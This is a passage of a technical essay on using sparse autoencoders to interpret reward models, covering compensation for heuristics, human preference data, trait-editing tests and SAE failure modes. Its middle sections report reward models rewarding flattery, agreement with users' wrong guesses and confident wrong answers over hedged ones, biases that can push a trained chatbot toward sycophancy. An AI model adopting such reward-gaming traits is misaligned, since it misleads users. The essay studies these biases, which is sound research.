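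Smith gives several reasons to doubt it. A network might use a direction as a counter, like a loop counter in a program. The counter would have a definite function but match nothing in the text, so reading the examples that activate it would not explain it. A network's knowledge might also be spread across many parts. For example, a network could play legal knight moves in chess by looking up a rule, or by using a collection of circuits and heuristics without representing the rule explicitly. A reward model's correction for useful addresses could likewise consist of many small adjustments, with no single feature for "this address helps".

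Labels can also be too narrow. While studying how small language models handle relative clauses, Smith found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. For many of them, the strongest examples in the full dataset suggested a more specific role. A label based on such examples may therefore not describe what the feature does in a particular computation.

In the comments, one reader pointed out that researchers could not tell with existing techniques whether the strong version was false or was true with features that humans cannot interpret. Smith agreed that the two claims were separate and hard to test, but thought the strong version made at least one prediction, that wide enough or well-tuned SAEs should converge on a model's true set of features. Smith knew of no evidence that they did, even in toy models. The same reader had tried with colleagues to steer language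 models by adding directions for various concepts. Many concepts did not steer well, which the reader took as weak evidence against the strong version. Steering can also fail for other reasons, such as a badly estimated direction.

Another reader thought features were most likely to be directions when a network has to combine concepts and make decisions in the same layer, because a decision boundary has a single direction perpendicular to it. Smith replied that this was an empirical question and that the best reason to believe in linear features was that researchers had found many that seemed robust. A reward model's output has such a direction, w, but knowing it reveals little about how the earlier layers determine where a response falls along it.

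A commenter also recommended *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a paper on how networks represent structured data. This matters for the web-address rule because "contains an address" and "the user asked for an address" can both be true when the response gives the wrong address. The sum of those two features does not show whether the address matches the request.

Smith's argument does not show that reward models correct their heuristics. Even if the strong version is true, later layers could still combine u and c, because the hypothesis concerns what a layer stores, not what the next layer does with it. If the strong version is false because weekday features are curved, the model could still penalise every address.

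### A testable definition of compensation

To test for compensation, researchers need exceptions of the kind nostalgebraist described, such as good answers with a working link that the user asked for. A reward model fully compensates for a heuristic on a set of exceptions if:

- the heuristic's features are active on the exceptions, but the model still scores them about right;
- removing some other computation lowers the exceptions to the scores that the heuristic alone would give;
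- the same removal leaves ordinary cases almost unchanged.

Because only differences between scores matter, "about right" has to mean something like ranking the answer with the link above the same answer without it. The requirement that ordinary cases stay the same guards against mistaking general damage for the loss of a correction. (For a heuristic that raises scores, such as the bonus for thanks, the removal should raise the exceptions instead.)

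In the rule r = 1 − 2u + 3uc, removing c lowers the score of a requested address from 2 to −1 and leaves the score of an unrequested address at −1. If the model stores the product uc as v, removing v has the same effect. The definition therefore works wherever the model computes the correction.

Compensation can also be partial. We can measure it by dividing the points the correction adds by the points the heuristic subtracts. In this example the ratio is 3/2, which is more than 1 because the correction turns the penalty into a bonus. In the earlier example, where web-address features subtracted a total of 7 points and a correction added 2, the ratio is 2/7, or 0.29. That model partly corrects its heuristic but still scores useful addresses much too low.

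The table shows what five versions of the model would do with an address the user asked for. The ablations leave the reconstruction error in place.

| What the model does | "Web address" feature | Score | Score after ablating that feature | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises every address | Active | −1 | 1 | The score is already too low, and a request makes no difference |
| Corrects the penalty with a feature the SAE learned | Active | 2 | 4 | Ablating the correcting feature gives −1 |
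| Corrects the penalty in a later layer | Active | 2 | 1 | Ablating "the user asked for an address" gives −1 |
| Corrects the penalty with something the SAE missed | Active | 2 | 4 | Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction gives −1 |
| Penalises only addresses nobody asked for | Inactive | 2 | 2 | The feature is inactive on other requested addresses too |

A correction that depends on a curve would appear either as extra features or as reconstruction error, so it does not need its own row. In a real model the numbers would be less tidy, and several of these mechanisms could operate at once.

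All five versions give an unrequested web address a score of −1, which rises to 1 when the researcher ablates the "web address" feature. Collecting more ordinary examples therefore cannot distinguish between the explanations.

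## Is the heuristic already in the human labels and in the model's behaviour?

Researchers can check for a suspected heuristic in two ways without using an SAE on the reward model. They can look through the training data to see whether annotators tended to choose responses with the trait it rewards, and they can edit that trait into or out of a response to see whether the score changes. If annotators favoured the trait, or the score changes with it, the heuristic is not an artefact of the SAE.

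### What annotators rewarded

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used SAEs to describe preference data rather than a reward model. They took pairs of responses from seven datasets and used an OpenAI model to turn each response into a text embedding, a vector that summarises its content. They then subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other and trained a separate SAE on the differences for each dataset, so each feature represents a way in which two responses differ, such as one using more emojis. Each SAE had only 32 features, with an average of four active on any pair.

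A language model wrote a label for each feature after reading five pairs on which the feature was strongly active. A second language model applied the label to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the label only if its judgements matched the feature's activity better than chance. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

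In HH, the dataset used to train the reward model in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points. Giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised it by 7 points. The human choices therefore show a penalty similar to the one Riggs found for "I don't know". Nostalgebraist also found web addresses more often in rejected responses, which matches the reward model's penalty for them.

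The reward model's penalty is also roughly compatible in size with the annotators' penalty. If a response would otherwise win half its comparisons, a drop of 14 percentage points leaves it winning 36 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that matched those choices would lower the response's score by about 0.6 points. Riggs's figure of 1.2 points came from one of the most affected responses, so the model's typical penalty may be no harsher than the annotators'.

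These features do not seem to depend much on the details of the method. Movva and colleagues got similar features when they repeated the analysis of HH with a different embedding model, and again with a different random seed. In Community Alignment, another of the datasets, some annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model classified 60 percent of these explanations as matching at least one of the four features active on the response pair, compared with 33 percent for four randomly chosen inactive features.

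A preference can reverse from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on chatbots' answers, but lower it on HH. One therefore has to check the dataset a reward model was trained on to learn whether it got a heuristic from its labels.

### What the missing third could contain

Movva and colleagues compared how well the features predicted people's choices with how well a reward model trained on the same data did. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a random pair that response A won higher than a random pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table also gives the AUC of a linear classifier that used the full embeddings of the responses.

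| Dataset | SAE features | Full embeddings | Reward model | SAE's share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On average, a few simple features close two thirds of the gap between guessing and the reward model's accuracy. On HH, the dataset that matters most for Riggs's result, they close less than a third of it.

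The SAE accounts for only part of the gap. On HH, the full embeddings fall 0.142 short of the reward model, and the SAE loses another 0.060. Enlarging the dictionary from 32 to 128 features did not improve AUC across the seven datasets.

Part of the gap on HH comes from the prompt, which these embeddings leave out. When Movva and colleagues added terms for interactions between prompt and response, the AUC on HH rose from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap to the reward model. A rule such as r = 1 − 2u + 3uc has an interaction term of this kind, 3uc, which makes the value of a web address depend on whether the user asked for it. Some of the remaining gap may come from correctness, which a text embedding is unlikely to capture.

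The gap shows that a reward model can learn more from these labels than 32 simple rules about the response, but the extra knowledge may not correct those rules. It could be good judgement, or it could be other crude cues that embeddings capture poorly, such as the punctuation in a web address.

The other two thirds also doesn't show that a reward model relies on these features. The SAEs take embeddings from a different model as input, not a reward model's activations, and a feature can predict people's choices without causing them. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness may dominate people's choices on those questions. Simple features would probably have explained less if those questions had been included.

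### Changing one trait at a time

Human labels can only suggest what a reward model might have learned. A researcher can test what it did learn by changing one trait of a response and scoring both versions. Language models now usually write the edited versions, but a model asked to turn a paragraph into a list may also tidy the wording. Reber, Richardson and colleagues showed in *RATE* that such side effects can badly bias the estimate of the trait's effect, and proposed rewriting twice. Suppose the original paragraph scores 2.0 and the list version scores 2.9, so the list seems to be worth 0.9 points. The language model then turns the list back into a paragraph, which scores 2.6. Both the list and the new paragraph have been rewritten, so only the 0.3-point difference between them comes from the list format, and the other 0.6 points come from the rewriting.

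Length is the most common confounder. Adding a web address, an apology or a word of thanks also makes the response longer, so the fair comparison is with a neutral addition of the same length. Measuring a preference for length itself requires text that adds words but no content. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) generates pairs of responses for this purpose and uses them to train reward models to separate quality from verbosity. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the traits most likely to accompany length, and warns that correcting only a reward model's length bias can push a chatbot in training towards those traits instead.

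Editing can also test for compensation, if the researcher makes the same edit in cases where the heuristic would be right and in cases where it would be wrong. For web addresses, this means adding a relevant address both for users who asked for one and for users who did not:

interaction = (change in score when the user asked) − (change in score when the user did not ask)

We first calculate the change in score within each prompt because training does not make scores comparable across prompts. Under the rule r = 1 − 2u + 3uc, adding an address changes the score by +1 if the user asked for one and by −2 otherwise, so the interaction (the difference between these changes) is 3. If a model penalises every address equally, both changes are −2 and the interaction is 0. An interaction well above zero would show that the model scores requested and unrequested addresses differently, but not where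 in the model this happens or whether an SAE would capture it.

Plausible explanations of a reward model's scores often fail when tested by editing the responses. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained language models to propose reasons why a reward model had scored one response above another. They tested each reason with two edits. Adding the trait given as the reason to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing the trait from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's score. For one reward model based on Llama 3, 48 percent of the best explainer's reasons passed both tests, compared with 36 percent of GPT-4o's and 21 percent of those from an older method with a fixed list of traits. On two other reward models, the best results were 41 and 45 percent.

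On the Llama 3 model, about 27 percent of the best explainer's reasons passed in one direction but not the other. This could be due to poor rewriting, or to an interaction in which the trait affects the score of one response but not the other. A label such as "penalises web addresses" could likewise hold for some responses but not others.

### Biases in recent reward models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that newer reward models still have crude preferences, though not always the ones Riggs found.

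Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026, *One Bias After Another*) tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. To test for length bias, they used school maths problems, each with a short correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong answer of about 184, and a padded correct answer of about 477. If length didn't matter, a model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. An older model preferred the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored the short wrong answer above the long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

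*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* also reports that standard reward models give lower scores to longer answers in maths. This is weaker evidence, because the paper compares average scores across answers to different questions, and the harder questions may have longer answers. Still, a "long response" feature that lowers the score would not be surprising in a recent model, even though the best-known length bias favours longer answers.

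To measure flattery, Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score. They then added the user's guess to the prompt and checked whether the model now preferred the answer that agreed with the guess.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong guess | Agreed with a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
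| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

The older model agreed with the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. Skywork-Qwen-8B usually kept to the correct answer. An SAE might find a "user agreement" feature in both models, but that feature would be a far more misleading summary of how Skywork-Qwen-8B scores. We cannot tell from these rates whether correctness outweighs a fixed bonus for agreement, or whether the bonus shrinks when the user is wrong.

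*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found some odder preferences by having a language model propose and refine possible biases. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. A developer would want neither preference, and the one for spacing is as superficial as anything Riggs found.

If a reward model's crude preferences worked together with a correction to produce good scores, training the model to ignore those preferences should make its judgements worse. He et al. ran a similar test. They identified six superficial traits that one reward model seemed to reward, such as padding and a polished style, added them to rejected responses, and trained the model on the result. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to superficial tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent, while its accuracy on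 a general test fell only from 63.5 to 62.2 percent. Most of the gain did not depend on targeting those traits, since training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised accuracy on the first test to 76.2 percent. Retraining may also have changed any correction along with the preferences, so this is only weak evidence that the preferences were not useful.

### How a slight lean in the labels becomes a firm rule

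A reward model can follow a trait much more consistently than the people who labelled its data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used the double-rewriting method to make 100 pairs of responses for each trait, asked three people to judge each pair, and compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models.

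The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of pairs for lists, but on more than half for jargon and vagueness. The models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on roughly 40 percent of pairs. If people and models had each picked at random, they would have disagreed on 50 percent.

The researchers then examined 2,500 examples from the dataset used to train all four models. When only one of two responses used a list, that response was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 percent. They concluded that the models may amplify small imbalances in the data.

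Some of this amplification would occur even in a reward model that matched its labels perfectly. If a trait wins a share p of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a score difference of

ln(p / (1 − p))

The score difference is 0.64 points for lists and 0.18 points for jargon. In edited pairs that differ only in jargon, the version with jargon would score 0.18 points higher, so the model would choose it in 100 percent of pairs, although the labels favoured it in only 54 percent. Win rates on edited pairs therefore exaggerate how much a trait matters, and the size of the score change is more informative.

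The same arithmetic helps to explain the disagreement over jargon. People in the training data chose jargon slightly more often than not, perhaps because it came with better answers, but liked it less once the researchers had isolated it. The arithmetic explains less about vagueness, which had about the same correlation with human choices in the training data as in the edited pairs. Checking the labels for vagueness would not have predicted the models' preference for it, so a feature's absence from the labels doesn't prove that it is an artefact.

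### Style features against honesty features

Another way to find out what preference data rewards is to train a model on it by adjusting only its SAE features. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) did this with two versions of Google's language model Gemma 2 in *The Anatomy of Alignment*. They left the model and its SAE unchanged and trained a small added network, called an adapter, to turn features up or down so that the model became more likely to produce preferred responses than rejected ones. They used a language model to sort the features into groups, including "style" (such as punctuation and list formatting) and "alignment" (such as honesty, safety and ethics).

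The researchers then switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time. The more the training loss rose, the more the adapter had relied on that group.

| Changes switched off | Loss, 2-billion-parameter model | Loss, 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one. When the researchers trained new adapters without access to style features, the models did better on a test of truthfulness, with the smaller one rising from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. The style and alignment features did not act independently in either model, since switching off both groups together raised the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the larger model, the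 loss rose by 1.64, compared with 0.21 and 0.75 for the groups alone.

This supports the view that style is an easy way to satisfy preference data, but it has serious limits as evidence about reward models. Ferrao and colleagues trained a text generator, and the preference labels in their dataset came from AI systems rather than people. The adapter could act only through SAE features at a single layer. If honesty depended on something the SAE had missed, the adapter could not have used it, so the result cannot rule out the artefact explanation. The adapter also damaged the models. In comparisons of open-ended answers, the larger model's win rate fell from 34.7 to 0.2 percent, and its accuracy on school maths fell from 76 percent to zero. The adapter lowered the loss in a way that a working reward model would not use to judge responses.

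### When people have good reason to prefer the trait

A simple preference is not necessarily a mistake. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people liked lists about as much as the reward models did. A study by He and colleagues found that one reward model favoured direct answers and explanations broken into steps, which are often better. Length can also go with quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which AI graders used checklists instead of human preferences. Longer responses tended to meet more of the items that required something to be present, but not more of those that required something to be absent. A feature for any of these traits could be simple, real and useful.

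But a good reason for a preference usually applies only in some contexts. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand. The annotators were penalising irrelevance. Three quarters of them placed themselves at the political centre or on the left, which makes a general dislike of environmentalism a less likely explanation. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise irrelevance, or it could learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it, because almost all the training pairs would fit both rules.

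To decide between them, one has to test the trait where the good reason no longer applies. Fein and colleagues did this for hedging. Penalising "I'm not entirely sure" makes sense when the answer is correct, because a direct answer is more useful. When the answer is wrong, the hedge makes it less misleading. A reward model that knows the answer should therefore rank the four possibilities like this:

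correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five models failed at the last step, preferring the direct wrong answer to the hedged one. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it by an average of 22.6 percent, because a confident wrong answer often scored higher. The annotators' good reason explains how the models could have learned to penalise hedging, but the models applied the penalty where that reason did not hold.

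These results rule out full compensation for hedging on the questions Fein and colleagues used, at least where the model could tell right from wrong. Partial compensation is still possible, because a preference rate does not show whether the penalty was smaller for wrong answers than for correct ones. Checking that would require the score changes.

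## How a sparse autoencoder can make a model look simpler than it is

A reward model can follow a crude rule and also do much that the rule leaves out, yet a list of its SAE features can show little besides the rule. This can happen for several reasons. Most would apply even if the reward model stored every concept as a direction, so they are separate from Gwern's worry about nonlinear computation.

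### Which features lower the training loss

An SAE has a limited number of features, and training favours those that lower its loss the most. A short calculation shows which ones they are. Suppose a concept has a direction perpendicular to all the others and is active at strength s on a share p of tokens. If the dictionary has no feature for the concept, the squared error on each of those tokens is s². If it has one, the best feature strength f is slightly below s, because the penalty adds λ for every unit of strength. Minimising

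(s − f)² + λf

gives f = s − λ/2, and the loss on each token falls by (s − λ/2)². Averaged over all tokens, the feature saves

p(s − λ/2)²

if s is greater than λ/2, and nothing otherwise.

If λ = 2, a "web address" direction that is active at strength 5 on one token in 100 lowers the SAE's loss by 0.16. A direction for "an address the user asked for", active at strength 2 on one token in 1,000, lowers it by only 0.001, even if it raises the reward model's score by more than the first direction reduces it. In real SAEs, directions overlap and features depend on one another, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why SAEs favour concepts that are strong, common and concentrated in one direction.

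### Why a cue survives and varied behaviour does not

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analysed what happens when a complex behaviour usually comes with a simple cue. Their example was reasoning, which in language models' output often comes with words such as "wait". They modelled the activation as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is a fixed direction for the cue and g is a random vector that varies equally in k − 1 other directions. The random part represents the many ways of writing out the same reasoning. Its squared length averages 1, so b² is the average squared length of the behaviour's part of the activation.

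They then assumed an ideal dictionary, with one feature for each of the k directions, all perpendicular. Without a sparsity penalty, this dictionary would reproduce h perfectly. With the penalty, the loss splits into a separate problem for each direction, and the calculation above applies to each one. A component smaller than λ/2 becomes zero, and a larger one shrinks by λ/2. (The proof allows negative strengths, which is equivalent to having two features that point in opposite directions.)

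The cue has all its strength in one direction, so it loses only λ/2. The behaviour's components have a typical size of b/√(k − 1), which gets smaller as the number of directions grows, until almost all of them fall below the threshold. Ma and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 gives an upper bound. On average, the share of the behaviour's squared length that the SAE keeps is at most

Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

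Here u is the threshold divided by the typical size of a component. The table uses b = 1 and λ = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.1. The last column comes from an exact formula in the proof.

| Directions the behaviour varies in | Typical size in each | Upper bound on share kept | Exact share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

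In every row, a cue with the same squared length as the behaviour (a = 1) keeps a strength of 0.9, and so 81 percent of its squared length.

In a reward model, the cue might be the presence of a web address, and the behaviour might be a judgement of how the address helps the user. That judgement could look different in every response, so even an SAE with a perfect dictionary would show the cue and miss the judgement.

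However, this depends on how the model stores the judgement. If the model has a single direction for "this link helps", an SAE can keep that direction as easily as the cue. A reward model must eventually combine everything that matters to its score in the single direction w, so the theorem is more worrying for middle layers, where a judgement may still involve many directions. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as a simplified motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train. In those experiments, inserting a few words activated many supposed reasoning features.

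The result also depends on the type of SAE. For a TopK SAE that keeps K features, Ma and colleagues show that the share kept is at most

K/(k − 1) × (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)

With K = 20 and 1,600 directions, this is 23 percent. If K stays fixed while the number of directions grows, the bound still approaches zero, but much more slowly than the one for the penalty. The Gated SAEs in Riggs's experiment correct the shrinkage of active features, but a weak component still has to pass the gate.

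Cui, Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They derive a formula for what an SAE learns when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The SAE recovers the true features if they are extremely sparse, meaning each is almost always inactive. Otherwise some features shrink or vanish, and shrinkage can change which feature appears strongest.

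The same penalty can also cause feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a broader one's role. For example, a feature for the word "short" can replace a feature for words starting with "s" whenever that word appears. The same could happen with web addresses. Suppose a reward model follows the rule r = 1 − 2u + 3v, where u marks any address and v marks one the user asked for, and stores u and v in perpendicular directions at strength 1. The penalty for representing a requested address is 2λ with two features, but √2·λ, or about 1.41λ, with a single feature pointing halfway between them.

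An SAE that merges the model's penalty for web addresses with its correction for requested ones would list one feature that subtracts 2 points for unrequested addresses and another that adds 1 point for requested ones. The list would show two sensible rules, with no sign of the separate penalty and correction. Absorption can therefore make a model's workings look simpler without making its judgement look cruder. If a "web address" feature doesn't activate on requested addresses, that is also weak evidence that the model doesn't penalise them.

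### Why simple concepts take up more of the activation

A network can compute two things equally well and still represent one much more strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. Each network had to report the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is hard. After training, the networks did both tasks perfectly on new lists.

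In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each answer explained. The easy answer explained over 50 percent and the hard one about 5 percent, yet the network computes both outputs linearly from that layer. Shifting the activation along the hard answer's direction reversed the network's hard answer without affecting the easy one, and this took a smaller shift than reversing the easy answer. The network therefore used its representation of the hard answer even though that answer explained little of the variance.

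The order of learning explains part of the gap. The networks learned the easy task almost immediately, and the easy answer's variance kept growing while they learned the hard task. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard task first, the gap narrowed.

The gap also arises because a network can compute a nonlinear function in more ways than a linear one. For example, "exactly one of X and Y" can be computed as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". Each version involves different intermediate results, so a network can use much of its activation for steps towards the hard answer and little for the answer itself. The gap disappeared when the researchers both trained the network on the hard task first and counted every pattern in that task's four inputs.

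An SAE inherits this bias because it minimises squared error. If two concepts are active equally often and one has ten times the variance, it is about 3.2 times as strong. With strengths of 3.2 and 1 and λ = 2, the formula above gives the easy concept a feature strength of 2.2 and drops the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues warn that SAEs may have this problem, but their demonstration used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance. Keeping two components preserved the easy answer perfectly, but the hard answer stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

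A reward model probably learned to recognise web addresses long before it was trained on human comparisons. It may learn whether an address helps the user much later, if at all, so it could plausibly represent the address more strongly. But networks do not always favour features that are easier or learned earlier. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned shape more slowly. Networks trained with one common optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) slightly favoured the hard answer. The transformers in these experiments were also trained on artificial tasks rather than on human preferences.

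The bias affects which concepts get into the dictionary more than how researchers later rank them, because ablating a weak feature can still change the score a lot.

### Why common features crowd out rare ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. The rarest features were active in about three in a million activations, and the most common in about six in 100.

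All four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered 43 percent of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. In this test, the most common 8 percent of features accounted for roughly 55 percent of all activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without learning most of the features.

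Recovery depended on the type of SAE as well as on how common the features were. When the researchers made all features equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them, so the data contained enough information to find them. But a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active features across a batch instead of the number for each input, found only 3 of the 3,200, even though it explained about 67 percent of the variance. The other two types did almost as badly.

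TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the artificial setup, because TopK SAEs did no better than the others in their comparison of trained and partly random SAEs on a language model. The features in that setup were also independent of one another, unlike those in real text, where a question about a website makes a web address more likely.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a broader feature is. They trained SAEs with only 4,096 features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the models do. None of the five types of SAE they tried performed perfectly, even though every feature in the test was a direction.

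The two groups disagree about which SAEs are best. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries with the more general features first, matched the true features best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with their own settings and a different measure, Matryoshka SAEs did worst and TopK SAEs did best. The choice of SAE and its settings can therefore change which features a researcher finds, but it is not clear which choice to trust.

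For a reward model, the missing features could be exceptions to a heuristic. If the user asked for only one in ten of the web addresses, a feature for requested addresses would be active at most a tenth as often as a feature for all addresses. Riggs and Brinkmann trained their SAEs on about 125 million tokens, so a correction active on one token in 10 million would have appeared only about a dozen times. But a general correction such as "the user asked for this" would apply to much more than web addresses and could be common enough for an SAE to learn.

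### What the encoder can separate

The encoder also restricts which concepts a single feature can pick out. In a ReLU SAE, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU SAE can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from all the others. The same is true of JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each feature.

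A response may or may not contain a web address, and the user may or may not have asked for one. These four combinations can be drawn as the corners of a square. A flat boundary can separate the corner where the user asked for an address and got one from the other three, so one feature can represent that combination. No flat boundary can separate the two cases where the response matches the request (an address when the user asked for one, and none when the user did not) from the two where it doesn't, because each pair lies at opposite corners. An SAE would need two features to separate these pairs. If an earlier layer had already computed whether the response matches the request and stored the result as a direction, one feature would be enough.

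In a TopK SAE, the region where a feature is active depends on the features competing with it. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains that this region looks like a wedge. The wedge shape lets the SAE separate concepts by angle even where a single flat boundary would not. However, k, the number of features that can be active at once, is the same for every input, although some concepts need more dimensions than others.

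Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial data. They first made clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept, and used the F1 score to measure how well single features picked out a cluster. The score is 1 if a feature is active on every point in the cluster and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but never above 0.5 on one closer to the centre that no flat boundary could isolate. TopK SAEs did somewhat poorly on both.

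In the second test, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE explained 80 percent of a concept's variance only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions. With k = 32, for example, it would miss much of a concept that occupied 62 dimensions. This is another reason an SAE can reproduce simple cues better than rich concepts.

The researchers saw similar patterns in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and in an image model, where some categories were harder for ReLU and JumpReLU features to isolate than others. But they studied concepts that exclude one another, such as different parts of speech. A response can contain a web address, be polite and answer the question at once, so the exact scores may not be a good guide to reward models.

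Garg and colleagues' work implies that an encoder may fail to isolate a concept even if the model stores it as a direction. An encoder that selects features in several steps can sometimes do better than one that selects them all at once. Each neuron in the reward model's next MLP can fail in the same way, but the model can combine many neurons and use further layers.

### How the search favours surface cues

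Even a perfect SAE would leave researchers with thousands of features to choose from. Riggs looked for influential features in the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, which seems reasonable but can remove the very cases where a correction operates. Take the rule r = 1 − 2u + 3uc, where c marks that the user asked for an address:

| Prompt | Score without an address | Score with an address | Gap |
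|---|---|---|---|
| User did not ask for an address | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| User asked for an address | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the responses differ only in whether they contain an address, a search that keeps the larger gaps keeps only prompts where the user did not ask for one, so every pair it keeps shows the penalty without the correction. If the correction exactly cancelled the penalty, the gap would be zero, and the search would be even less likely to keep pairs where the correction applies. In real data, other differences between responses also affect the gap, so the search would keep some of these pairs, but it would still favour uncorrected cases.

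Ranking features one at a time also places a concept lower if the SAE has split it among many features. Researchers often score a feature by Cohen's d, which is the difference between its average activations on two kinds of text, divided by the typical spread. Suppose a cue feature is active at strength 1 in 60 percent of good responses and 20 percent of bad ones, which gives it a d of 0.89. Suppose also that 20 features represent different ways of being helpful, and that each is active in 3 percent of good responses and 1 percent of bad ones, never two at once. Together they separate good responses from bad ones exactly as well as the cue feature does, but each has a d of only 0.14.

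Ranking features by a different measure may not help. Ma and colleagues ranked the features of one language model by Cohen's d, by how well each feature's activation distinguished reasoning from other text, and by how much more often it was active on reasoning. The three lists of 100 features overlapped substantially, and 90 to 96 features in each responded to inserted words. All three rankings used a feature's highest activation in a passage, which favours features that respond strongly to one word over those that are moderately active throughout.

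Riggs instead ranked features by their estimated effect on the score, but if 20 features share an effect equally, each gets only a twentieth of it and may miss the top 300. Simple concepts can face this disadvantage too. The SAEs divided web addresses among many features, and several of those still made the list.

Labelling adds a further bias towards surface cues. Suppose a feature responds to any source that the reader cannot check, and nine in ten of its examples are web addresses. A researcher who reads five random examples has a 59 percent chance of seeing only web addresses, in which case "web address" will seem an excellent label. With 20 examples the chance falls to 12 percent. But researchers usually read the strongest examples, not random ones. If web addresses activate the feature slightly more than other sources do, reading more of the strongest examples may not correct the label.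 Sampling examples of every strength would work better. Korznikov and colleagues did this for SAEs on an image model and found that many of the trained features had no clear meaning.

### Which of these effects come from linearity

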